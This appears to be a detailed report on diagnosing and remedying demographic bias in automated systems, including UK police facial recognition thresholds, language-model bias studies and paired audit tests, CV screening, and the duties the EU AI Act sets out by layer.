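With no threshold, the algorithm put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database. The laboratory then ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database. The false positive identification rate is the share of those searches that returned at least one face above the threshold. The first two columns of the table below give the threshold and the share of searches that found a person who was in the database, and the others give the false positive identification rate by group.

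| Threshold | Person found | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At 0.80 the rate for Black men was 0.4%, so Black women account for almost all of the figure for Black people as a group. The differences between white people and the other two groups, and between Black women and Black men, were statistically significant.

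The sizes of the ratios are much less certain. The 9.9% comes from photographs of about 60 women and has a margin of error of roughly 5 points. The 0.04% for white people has a standard error as large as the figure, so it probably comes from pictures of a single volunteer. News reports said the system produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. That matches the rates at a threshold of 0.80 (9.9% and 0.1%), but at 0.70 the ratio is about 5, even though the difference between the two rates grows from 10 to 57 points.

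### Where the police disparity begins

The laboratory took its photographs in the same ways for every group, most were of good quality, and no police officer influenced the results. The gap therefore appears in the algorithm's scores before police act on them. Poor photographs and careless officers may add to the gap, but they can't be its only source.

The unequal scores could come from data bias, model bias or both. Neither the laboratory's report nor the Home Office's summary describes the photographs that Cognitec trained the algorithm on, so outsiders can't tell which, as with the algorithms that NIST tests. To find out, Cognitec would have to disclose its data and retrain the algorithm with either the data or the method changed.

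A wrong match can harm the person whose photograph is in the database by making them a suspect. This person usually belongs to the same demographic group as the unknown person in the search, so the groups at risk depend on whom the police look for as well as on the algorithm. The laboratory estimated that at a threshold of 0.70, with equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the wrong top candidates and white men 4%. When the laboratory weighted the searches to match each group's share of arrests, the figure for Black women fell to 9% and the figure for white men rose to 29%.

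The laboratory concluded that the mix of people in the searches can matter more than the algorithm's bias. That is true of these totals, but Black women accounted for only 1% of the arrests, so 9% is still a large excess. Part of the excess arises because Black women made up a sixth of the test database.

The real database is larger and less balanced. If its 19 million photographs had the same mix as those arrests, it would contain about six times as many photographs of Black women as the test database and more than 400 times as many of white men. More photographs give a search more chances to find a lookalike, so the rates for white men would probably rise the most. The test is good evidence that the scores are unequal, but its rates can't be applied directly to police searches.

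### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

The laboratory shared its first findings with the Home Office in March 2024, according to *Police*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026). *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reconstructs what happened next from internal documents. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold. This greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

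Of the evidence on either system, this comes closest to an experiment on an operational cause, because the threshold changed while the algorithm stayed the same. According to the council's documents, the change significantly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and sex. The police then knowingly restored the setting that let more of the unequal scores through. From then on, the choice of threshold was an operational cause of the disparity, whatever Cognitec did in development.

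The documents also describe a significant loss of "operational effectiveness". The fall from 56% to 14% is in the share of searches that returned a possible match, right or wrong, so it doesn't measure how much useful information the police lost. On the laboratory's photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed all the false matches and only about 7% of the correct ones. Pictures used in real searches are often much worse, which can lower the true match's score, so the police probably lost a larger share of correct matches. They could have measured this by running both thresholds on the same searches and recording which leads turned out to be right.

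A very high threshold would also treat the groups differently. At 0.90, the algorithm found 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91% of the white ones and 87% of the Black ones. Unlike a false match, a miss does not turn an innocent person into a suspect, though it may let an offender escape.

DESIblitz quotes the police chiefs' lead for the database as saying they did not take the decision lightly and made it to protect the public. The official also said they were confident that training and guidance would protect people from the bias.

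The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use. According to the Home Office's summary, the algorithm at that threshold finds a person who is in the database in over 99% of searches. If that figure comes from the laboratory's test, the threshold is probably about 0.80 or lower, because at 0.85 the figure was 97.4%. At 0.80 or below, the differences between groups are substantial. The Home Office described them as arising in "a limited set of circumstances", which seems too mild if those circumstances include the threshold that police normally use.

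### What the inspectors found

The government asked HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, to examine whether the bias had affected anyone, and the inspectorate published its report in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, quotes some of the findings. Some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence. Others made too few further enquiries before acting, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action.

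Some users had submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces, which made reliable matches less likely. The inspectors also found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, so people who should no longer have been in the database could still be falsely matched. The algorithm remained more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

These are operational faults, but their effect on the disparity is less clear. If officers trusted matches too much regardless of ethnicity, they would pass on the algorithm's unequal errors without increasing the ratio between groups. More innocent people would still be investigated, and most of the additional people could come from the groups with more false matches. If officers checked matches less carefully for some groups, the ratio would grow. The quoted findings do not show which happened. To find out, the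 inspectors would need to compare the share of wrong matches that officers pursued in each group.

Poor pictures make the system less reliable, but they widen the gap between groups only if some groups have worse pictures or if poor pictures reduce the algorithm's accuracy more for some groups than for others. The laboratory could test the second possibility by blurring all its photographs by the same amount and repeating the searches.

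The stored photographs can be faulty too. In 2017 the biometrics commissioner, Paul Wiles, warned that the uneven quality of custody images could lead to "false intelligence or wrongful allegations", according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. More recently, Scotland's biometrics commissioner found that a sizeable proportion of the custody photographs taken there between 2019 and 2024 were unsuitable for face searches, according to the BBC's *Custody photos 'too poor' for facial recognition software*. Cognitec's algorithm searches these photographs, but there is no indication that it learned from them, so this does not appear to be data bias. Retraining the algorithm on better pictures would leave the bad photographs in the database.

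Police had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database as of November 2025, according to Wilding and Boffey. Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, describe the arrest of Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton. Software used nationally had wrongly matched him with another man of South Asian heritage, and police held him for almost ten hours over a burglary in a city he had never visited. The case shows that an error can get past the human checks, but one case isn't enough to tell how often that happens or whether it happens more to some groups.

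The number of searches also matters, because each search is another chance for a false match. Early in 2025 the same inspectorate had urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to search relevant databases before closing any investigation with a usable image, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, attributes to the inspectors a figure of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and says that 74% returned at least one possible match. That is far above the 14% recorded at the higher threshold, which is further evidence that police were not generally using that setting.

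### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office announced in December 2025 that it had bought a new algorithm and would begin operational tests early in 2026. It has also published the National Physical Laboratory's test of an Idemia algorithm for a Home Office face-matching programme. This algorithm is apparently the replacement. Idemia is one of the companies whose newer systems had smaller gaps in false positive rates in the Federation of American Scientists' comparison.

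Apparently no one had publicly confirmed by early December 2026 that the new algorithm had replaced Cognitec's. The inspectors found continuing bias, which suggests that the old algorithm was still in use during at least part of their inspection. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), published in November, the government promised new legislation and an independent oversight body with powers to enforce standards.

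The Home Office says that the new algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation". But Cognitec's false positives also did not differ significantly between groups at a threshold of 0.85. The new algorithm is an improvement if it finds more of the right people at a setting like that, and if police keep to the setting. If forces again lower the threshold because they get too few leads, smaller differences in the scores could reappear in the results.

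A good result would also help with diagnosis. Suppose the new algorithm finds as many of the right people in the same photographs as the old one, at settings where the old one made very unequal errors. Then the photographs and the faces in them could not explain the old gap. It would have to come from how Cognitec trained or designed its algorithm, though it would still be impossible to tell which.

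### How far each disparity can be attributed

| Layer | Smart Check | Police face search |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The labels were subjective and covered only people under investigation; their share of the gap is unknown | The training data are unknown |
| Model | Reweighting equalised wrong flags in the existing data; it may have caused the reversal | Scores were unequal on good photographs, because of the training data, the design or both |
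| Operational | The bias reversed in live use, for unknown reasons | A higher threshold reduced the bias, and police lowered it again; the effect of over-reliance by group is unknown |

None of these entries can be expressed in percentage points. For Smart Check, a Shapley calculation would need results from every combination of old and new applicants, weights and reviewing standards, and the city has results for only some combinations. For the police system, the laboratory measured how the gap changes with the threshold on test photographs, but no one has published the gap in real investigations.

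Changing one thing at a time mattered more for finding the source of unfairness than how much was disclosed. Amsterdam gave outsiders access to its model, but the applicants and the consequences of the reviewers' verdicts both changed between its tests and its pilot. The city had also reweighted the model. The British police disclosed very little, but they changed a single setting for about a month and counted the results.

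The police could fill the biggest gap in their evidence without Cognitec's help by recording, for each possible match, the score, the person's demographic group, what the officers did, and whether the match proved correct. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the data protection regulator has already asked forces to keep clearer records and check their systems for bias.

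Amsterdam would have to recheck the pilot's applications blind and run both versions of the model on them, but it has no plans to use AI for this purpose again. It has gone back to caseworkers, who, according to its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

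## Diagnosing systems built on language models

Smart Check and the police algorithm were each built for one job. A large language model, which learns to produce text from huge amounts of it, can serve thousands of products at once. An insurer might use one to sort claims while a recruiter uses the same model to read CVs. A disparity in either product could come from the shared model's training or from something the company using it added.

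Developers train these language models in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. The resulting base model can continue a passage but doesn't reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers train it further on example answers and on ratings that people or other models give its own answers. They often train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate the ratings, and use its scores to adjust the main model.

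The pre-training text, the example answers and the ratings belong to the data layer. The way developers carry out both stages of training belongs to the model layer. The operational layer contains everything that deployers and users add:

- the task
- the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message
- documents that the product looks up and attaches to the request
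- memory, meaning details stored from past chats
- the user's own wording

A system prompt is a model choice if the provider wrote it and an operational choice if the deployer did. Maghool and Ceravolo put prompt design in the same stage as post-training, but asking who made the choice is more useful, as it is with thresholds.

| Suspected source | Comparison | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text | The same model design, trained on different text | The developer, or researchers with open data and enough computing power |
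| Post-training | The base model and its post-trained version | Anyone who has both versions |
| The deployer's additions | The bare model and the finished product, given the same requests | The deployer |
| Clues about the user | Identical requests, with only the name, dialect or stored details changed | Anyone who can use the product |

### Changing the training text

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared 25 small models with the same design but trained on different text. They gave each model pairs of sentences, one repeating a stereotype and the other contradicting it. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence, so 50% means no overall preference.

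Changing the training text changed the scores, but not in a simple way. Leaving out text from Reddit brought gender scores closer to 50% on both standard tests, but it moved race scores in opposite directions on the two tests. On one of the tests, a model trained on one collection of text scored 61.0% and a model trained on another scored 61.9%. A model trained on a mixture of the two, with three-quarters of the text from the second collection, scored 63.5%.

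Some of these differences may be due to chance. The study also compared ten smaller models that differed only in their random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. On one test, these models' overall scores varied by 3.9 points, and their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4. Anyone who trains only one model on each collection could easily mistake a chance difference for an effect of the data.

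In one model, the bias score rose most sharply in the first 7% of pre-training, while the model was still learning basic language skills. The preference for stereotypes also tended to be stronger where the stereotyped words occurred together more often in the training text. This is further evidence that the bias comes from the data, though a correlation is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes the training text.

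### Comparing base and post-trained models

Yahia and colleagues found that post-training changed these preferences only slightly. Stereotypes about professions became 14.1% stronger in OLMo 2 and 9.7% stronger in Qwen2.5, but 8.9% weaker in Llama 3.2. Stereotypes about race became slightly weaker in all three.

They also looked inside the models. Adding noise to the word that names the group (such as "Italy" in a sentence about lazy people) disrupted the model's preference, and copying the undisturbed internal signals back in restored some of it. Signals copied from the base model into the post-trained model worked about as well as the post-trained model's own, and vice versa, so post-training apparently left the underlying associations in place.

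A base model and its post-trained version share the same pre-training, so comparing them can't show whether different pre-training would have mattered more. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, solved this by swapping the post-training data. They used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each with its own set of example instructions and answers, and trained each model separately on both sets. They repeated the training with three random seeds and measured 32 biases. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models trained on the same examples. But these were cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate", and disparities between groups may not follow the same pattern.

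Pre-training can also influence how a model learns from ratings. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same ratings but from different base models. When the models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built from Llama gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom", and the one built from Gemma to versions of "Love". An auditor who inspected only the ratings could not explain this difference.

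### Reward models and dialect

A reward model that misjudges some people's language gives the main model worse guidance about how to answer them. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 requests, each with a better and a worse answer. They used software to translate the requests and answers into African American English, then checked how often each reward model still scored the better answer higher. Accuracy fell in all 17, by an average of 4 points, and the fall was statistically significant in 12.

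The errors could matter for safety. One reward model correctly preferred a refusal when the request was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but when the request was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it preferred an answer that gave the number.

It is less clear that reward models penalise African American English itself. All 17 gave higher scores to standard English than to the software's translations. But on pairs of texts written by people, six scored standard English higher, nine scored African American English higher and two showed no significant difference. The software's translations may have scored lower because they read unnaturally. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) also found inconsistent preferences in ten reward models, which tended to favour standard English in problems about algorithms and African American English in problems about logic and planning.

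Other work has found broader disparities. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) reports that all eight leading reward models it tested scored demographic groups significantly differently, although the gaps were smaller in the two best performers. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) measured how closely reward models' preferences matched different groups' opinions, and found that groups that ranked low in one model generally ranked low in the others. None of these tests measures how much of a reward model's bias reaches the finished chatbot.

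Elle looked for the source of the accuracy gap between dialects. One possible source was the tokenizer, the software that splits text into pieces before the model reads it. It can keep "building" whole but break "buildin'" into three pieces. Elle tested nine models with their input split letter by letter instead. The gap widened in five of them and narrowed in four, so the way the tokenizer splits a request can't be the whole explanation. Elle also found unequal treatment at every other stage, but it trained no new models and so could not identify where the gap originated.

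### A paired test with invented counts

An outsider can test a finished product by sending it the same request twice and changing only a clue about the person. Suppose the insurer uses a language model to read claims and recommend payment or investigation. An auditor takes 1,000 honest claims and submits each under a name common in group A and again under a name common in group B.

| | Group B name: investigate | Group B name: pay |
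|---|---|---|
| **Group A name: investigate** | 75 | 25 |
| **Group A name: pay** | 45 | 855 |

The system recommends investigating 100 claims under group A names and 120 under group B names, a gap of 2 percentage points. Only the 70 claims with different recommendations tell us anything about the gap. If names made no difference, those 70 should split about evenly. McNemar's test checks whether the split is too uneven to be chance:

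(|45 − 25| − 1)² / (45 + 25) = 361/70 = 5.2

Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The margin of error for the gap is about 1.6 points. If the auditor had sent 1,000 claims with group A names and a different 1,000 with group B names, the margin would have been about 2.7 points, and the same gap could have been due to chance.

A language model can also give different answers to the same request, so the auditor should send some requests twice, unchanged. If 6% of the recommendations change anyway, most of the 70 disagreements probably come from this randomness, and the evidence of bias is that more of them go in one direction than the other.

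The auditor repeats the test on the bare model, with a minimal instruction and no attached documents or stored details, to find out whether the insurer's additions contribute to the gap. If the split narrows to 31 to 29, a gap of only 0.2 points, the auditor can restore the additions one at a time to see when the larger gap returns.

The test measures only the effect of the name. The system could treat both names identically and still flag more of group B's honest claims, because group B writes differently or makes more claims by phone. Names can suggest income or education as well as ethnicity, so the auditor should use many names for each group.

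### What tests of CV screening have found

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran this kind of test on 14 models. They wrote 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles for about 6,000 real job advertisements in the United States. The profiles in each pair differed only in the applicant's name, which was typical of Black Americans in one and white Americans in the other. They asked each model whether to invite the applicant to a telephone interview.

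| Model | Release | White rate minus Black rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 points (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 points (not significant) |

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white applicants, and nine significantly favoured Black applicants. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

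Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training reversed the gap. This is plausible, but each new model may also have had different pre-training text and a different design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training. Their explanation may still be consistent with the finding that post-training barely changes stereotypes, because post-training could change how a model treats job applicants while the model still assigns a higher probability to stereotyped sentences. This is hard to test directly because base models are poor at answering the questions recruiters ask.

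The direction of the gap also depends on the question the model is asked. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymous CVs, for men and women from six ethnic groups. They asked five models to estimate the applicant's salary, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men.

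Besides the names, the versions differed in their descriptions, with words such as "decisive" in men's CVs and "empathetic" in women's. To separate the two effects, the researchers repeated the test on 300 CVs with the descriptions held constant. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the salary gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. An employer who removed only the names would have left much of the gap in place.

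The wording of job advertisements may matter too. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes earlier work in which advertisements in male-dominated fields emphasised leadership and technical expertise, and ChatGPT reproduced this gendered framing when it assessed applicants.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of an operational cause. The researchers kept the models and CVs the same and changed the prompt. With a simple prompt that included an instruction not to discriminate, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and others showed little bias. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always favouring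 Black applicants over white applicants and women over men, even though the prompt still included the instruction not to discriminate.

The models' written reasoning before each decision sounded neutral, so a recruiter reading it would not have noticed the bias. Removing names would not be enough, because a mention of a historically Black college could also affect the decision. The added details brought out the gap, but the models must already have had some tendency to respond to race and sex. The cause therefore lies in both layers, much as a low threshold lets through a difference already in the scores.

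### Names, dialect and weaker English

In 2024, OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* examined how a user's name affects ChatGPT's answers and reported that less than 1% of the differences associated with names reflected a harmful stereotype. The same year, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues found in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* that language models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English, and that models could show this prejudice without expressing it openly.

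Later research suggests that finding little bias in tests that use names is weak evidence that a model treats dialects fairly. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, used 14.8 million prompts to ask GPT-5.2 and two smaller models for advice on health, salaries and the law. They signalled the user's race or sex through a name, past conversations or a direct statement, and they also used dialect to signal race. The correct advice never depended on the user's race or sex.

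In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two kinds of clue gave clearly opposite results about which race received more favourable answers. If the direction most clues agreed on is treated as correct, a test using only one kind of clue would have got the direction wrong 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for sex. Names rarely disagreed with the majority, but dialect did in six of the nine combinations. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) similarly found that different clues produced different disparities, and that very explicit clues had stronger effects.

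A model can treat a user differently without identifying the user's race. OLMo 2 never predicted that someone writing in African American English was Black, yet it had the largest dialect disparities of the three models. It may have been responding to the wording. Tonneau and colleagues found that the reading level of the prompt was related to the answer in all nine combinations. Deleting stored details about race would not correct a disparity caused by wording.

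Dialect also affects accuracy. Elle adapted an existing set of reasoning problems, each in both standard and African American English. Accuracy was 3.09 points lower on the African American English versions. Translating the standard versions or adding typing errors to them reduced accuracy by no more than 1.23 points. The gap appeared in every model family tested, including GPT-5.5.

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that all the models it tested performed worse for users with weaker English or less education. Performance dropped most for users with both disadvantages, and Claude also withheld information from less educated users more often. Those models are now old, so a deployer should test the current one. It should test the effect of memory, using a stored note that the user speaks little English, separately from the effect of wording,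 using a request written in imperfect English.

### What stored details do to the answers

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, tested 15 models on emotional understanding. A typical question asks what someone is most likely to feel after an unexpected promotion. The answers should not depend on who is asking, and the researchers removed questions where reviewers thought they might. Each model answered the questions first without a stored user profile, then with profiles of wealthy, well-connected users and of users facing hardship.

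| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6% | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |

Profiles significantly changed accuracy in 11 of the 15 models, usually for the worse. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, any profile lowered accuracy by at least 10 points, but accuracy differed by less than 3 points between the two kinds of user. Comparing the bare model with the product would therefore show that memory has a large effect, but the deployer has to compare different users' profiles to find out how unequal that effect is. Qwen2.5 7B did better for disadvantaged users, so a deployer can't assume that another model's result applies to its own.

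Tests of bare models can miss such effects. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) found that answers varied more when models had real users' personal context than when they received the same questions in isolation. The results for GPT-5.2 have a related weakness, because Tonneau and colleagues tested it through the developer API, and the public chatbot may have different instructions and filters.

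### Secret training data and silent updates

Suppose a chatbot gives worse answers to people who write in a particular dialect. The pre-training text may have contained too little of the dialect, or the people who rated answers may have marked it down. Or the developers may have sampled both the text and the ratings fairly but trained the model with a method that favours common forms of English. All three causes could produce the same answers, so no number of paired tests could distinguish them. As with the police algorithm, someone would have to retrain the model with one thing changed, which outsiders can't do without the data and the training method.

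Some models, such as Llama, are partly open. Researchers can download and compare Llama's base and post-trained versions, but they can't change the original training text and retrain the model. OLMo's developers have also published its data and training methods, which is why it appears in so many of these experiments. But the largest model that Yahia and colleagues studied had 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), so their results may not hold for the leading commercial systems. Mire and colleagues point out that even public ratings usually come with little information about the people who gave them.

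Diagnosis is also harder if the provider replaces the model without telling the deployer, because the gap between groups may change while the insurer's prompt, documents and customers stay the same. Going by the CV-screening results, an employer that moved from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o-mini would have gone from favouring white applicants to favouring Black ones without changing its own instructions.

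To detect such a change, the insurer can send the same 1,000 pairs of claims every month. Suppose the split is 45 to 25 against group B in March and 20 to 50 in June, now against group A. The gap has moved by 5 points, well outside the margin of about 2.3 points. If the prompt, the attached documents and the settings are the same, the model itself has almost certainly changed.

The insurer should store the model's answers as well as the requests, along with any version number the provider supplies. An insurer can replay old claims on the launch version of a model it owns, but not on a provider's model once the provider has withdrawn that version. For the insurer, the new gap is operational, because it appeared in use and the insurer did not retrain the model. For the provider, the cause could be the data or the model, and only the provider has the records to find out which.

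## Choosing the remedy and deciding who must act

An organisation that finds a disparity often can't repair its cause. An employer that buys a hiring tool can change the cut-off score or stop using the tool, but only the vendor can retrain the model. The vendor may never see what recruiters do with the scores. Whoever diagnoses the disparity therefore has to decide who will make the repair as well as what it should be.

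### Remedies for each cause

| Cause | Remedy | Main cost | Who can do it | How to confirm it in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Data:** too few records of a group | Collect more | Money, months of delay, loss of privacy | Provider, often with the deployer's help | The group's error rate falls on new cases |
| Less accurate labels for a group | Relabel blind | Expert time | Whoever holds the case files | A fresh blind sample confirms the labels equally often in each group |
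| Skewed mix of cases | Reweight the records | Little money, perhaps some accuracy | Provider | The gap closes on live cases as well as old ones |
| **Model:** wrong target | Predict something closer to the aim | Retraining, perhaps linking new records | Provider | People with equal scores have equal need on an independent measure |
| Features that stand in for group membership | Remove or replace them | Some accuracy, and the gap may widen | Provider | Both versions run on the same live cases |
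| Training that favours the majority | Change the objective or the type of model | Computing time, perhaps overall accuracy | Provider | Each group's own error rates |
| **Operational:** a harmful setting | Change it | More missed cases or more staff work | Whoever controls the setting | Both settings run on the same cases |
| Uneven reliance by staff | Change review procedures | Staff time | Deployer | Similar override rates at similar scores, plus blind rechecks |
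| Use on the wrong people or for the wrong purpose | Limit the use | Lost benefit on the excluded cases | Deployer, or provider by contract | Access logs show no use outside the limits |
| Feedback | Check random cases | Checks on people with low scores | Deployer | Recorded rates follow those in the random sample |
| No repair works | Withdraw the system | Return to an older process | Deployer or regulator | Measure the gap in the older process too |

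A remedy has to be confirmed on live cases because it can work on old records and fail in use, as Amsterdam's reweighting did. A simple before-and-after comparison can also mislead, because organisations tend to act after an unusually bad month, and the gap would probably have shrunk a little the next month anyway. Running the old and new versions on the same cases avoids this problem.

Knowing how large an improvement to expect also helps. In a simulation based on patients' actual illnesses, Black patients' share of extra care rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Changing the target from cost to a closer measure of need had a much smaller effect, although Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, attribute the full rise to that change. A hospital that expected 46.5% would wrongly conclude that its new target had failed.

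Several of these remedies can run one after another. Suppose the insurer's system wrongly flags 125 more honest claims a month in group B than in group A, and retraining will take nine months. If a higher threshold for phone claims immediately cuts the excess to 80 a month, about 400 fewer honest customers will have their payments delayed while the developers retrain the model.

*Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), a technical specification from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, covers these methods at every stage of a system's life. It applies to models that sort cases into categories or predict numbers.

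### Making up for a fault in another layer

A deployer that can't get a model retrained may try to correct the model's output, for example by giving each group its own threshold. Whether this works depends on the fault. In the earlier example of bell-shaped scores, innocent people averaged 0 in group A and 0.5 in group B, and guilty people averaged 3 in both. At a threshold of 2, the system flagged 2.3% of innocent people in group A and missed 15.9% of guilty ones. The table shows what happens in group B with two faults.

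| Fault in group B's scores | Group B's threshold | Innocent people flagged | Guilty people missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's are 0.5 too high | 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Everyone's are 0.5 too high | 2.5 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Only innocent people's are 0.5 too high | 2 | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| Only innocent people's are 0.5 too high | 2.5 | 2.3% | 30.9% |

If the fault shifts every score in a group by the same amount, a separate threshold for that group cancels it exactly. But when innocent and guilty people in the group become harder to tell apart, changing the threshold only reduces one type of error by increasing the other. Restoring the lost information requires better data or a better model.

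The legal objection is that a group-specific threshold treats two people with the same score differently because of their race or sex. In the United States, a 1991 amendment to the Civil Rights Act bars employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. European law allows decisions based on ethnicity only in narrow circumstances. Defenders of separate thresholds can answer that a common threshold already treats equally risky people differently if one group's scores are inflated. That is a good argument about fairness, but it doesn't remove the legal risk.

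Group-specific thresholds also have practical problems. The deployer must know each person's group when it makes the decision, and must decide how to treat people who belong to several groups or decline to state one. The right thresholds can change with the population, just as a correction for general intensive-care patients widened the gap among cardiac patients. If the labels are wrong, thresholds that equalise the measured error rates may leave the real ones unequal.

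Correcting the source of the shift is usually better. If the inflated scores come from one type of camera or one claim form, the deployer can recalibrate scores from that source without asking anyone's ethnicity. It should still tell the provider, because the adjustment only masks the fault in the deployer's own results and other customers would still be affected.

### How duties follow the layers in the EU AI Act

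Most duties in the EU AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, including those used for recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits, and the pricing of life and health insurance. Fraud checks on household claims don't appear to be among these uses, so the hypothetical insurer might not have these duties, but an employer that uses AI to screen applicants generally would.

| Article | Who must act | Main duty | Layer |
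|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Provider | Check training and test data for bias, and take steps to prevent and reduce it | Data |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it, and stay alert to automation bias | Operational, through design |
| 15 | Provider | Reduce the risk of biased feedback in systems that keep learning after sale | Operational, through design |
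| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers, check input data under its control, monitor use, and suspend it if there is a serious risk | Operational |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life | All three |

No article of the Act deals specifically with model bias. Article 10 covers part of it by requiring providers to examine their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, such as the assumption that the cost of care measures need. Feedback comes under more than one article. A model that its provider retrains once a year might fall outside Article 15, but the bias check in Article 10 applies especially where outputs influence later inputs. The Act doesn't set a maximum gap for any of these checks.

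Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 10, 14, 15 and 26. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Lawmakers said they postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

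Going by the start dates in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, Article 72 is not in the postponed part of the Act, so it has formally applied since August 2026. It probably has little effect yet, because lawmakers postponed the main rules that define high-risk systems. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

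According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system already on the market by December 2027 has to comply only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption for older systems also covers later copies of the same type and model, so a vendor could keep selling an unchanged hiring tool to new private customers for years. This may discourage repairs, because retraining that counts as a significant change in design would trigger all the duties.

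The new Article 4a, which has already taken effect, gives deployers, too, permission to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity and health, to find and correct bias if other data won't do. Lawmakers acknowledged in the preamble that deployers' actions can also cause bias, but the article doesn't require deployers to look for it.

The conditions also limit how the provider and deployer can work together. Whoever uses the sensitive data can't share them with other parties, and must delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. An employer that finds a gap may therefore have to send its vendor totals for each group instead of individual records. It should keep those totals, because it will need them to tell whether the gap has returned.

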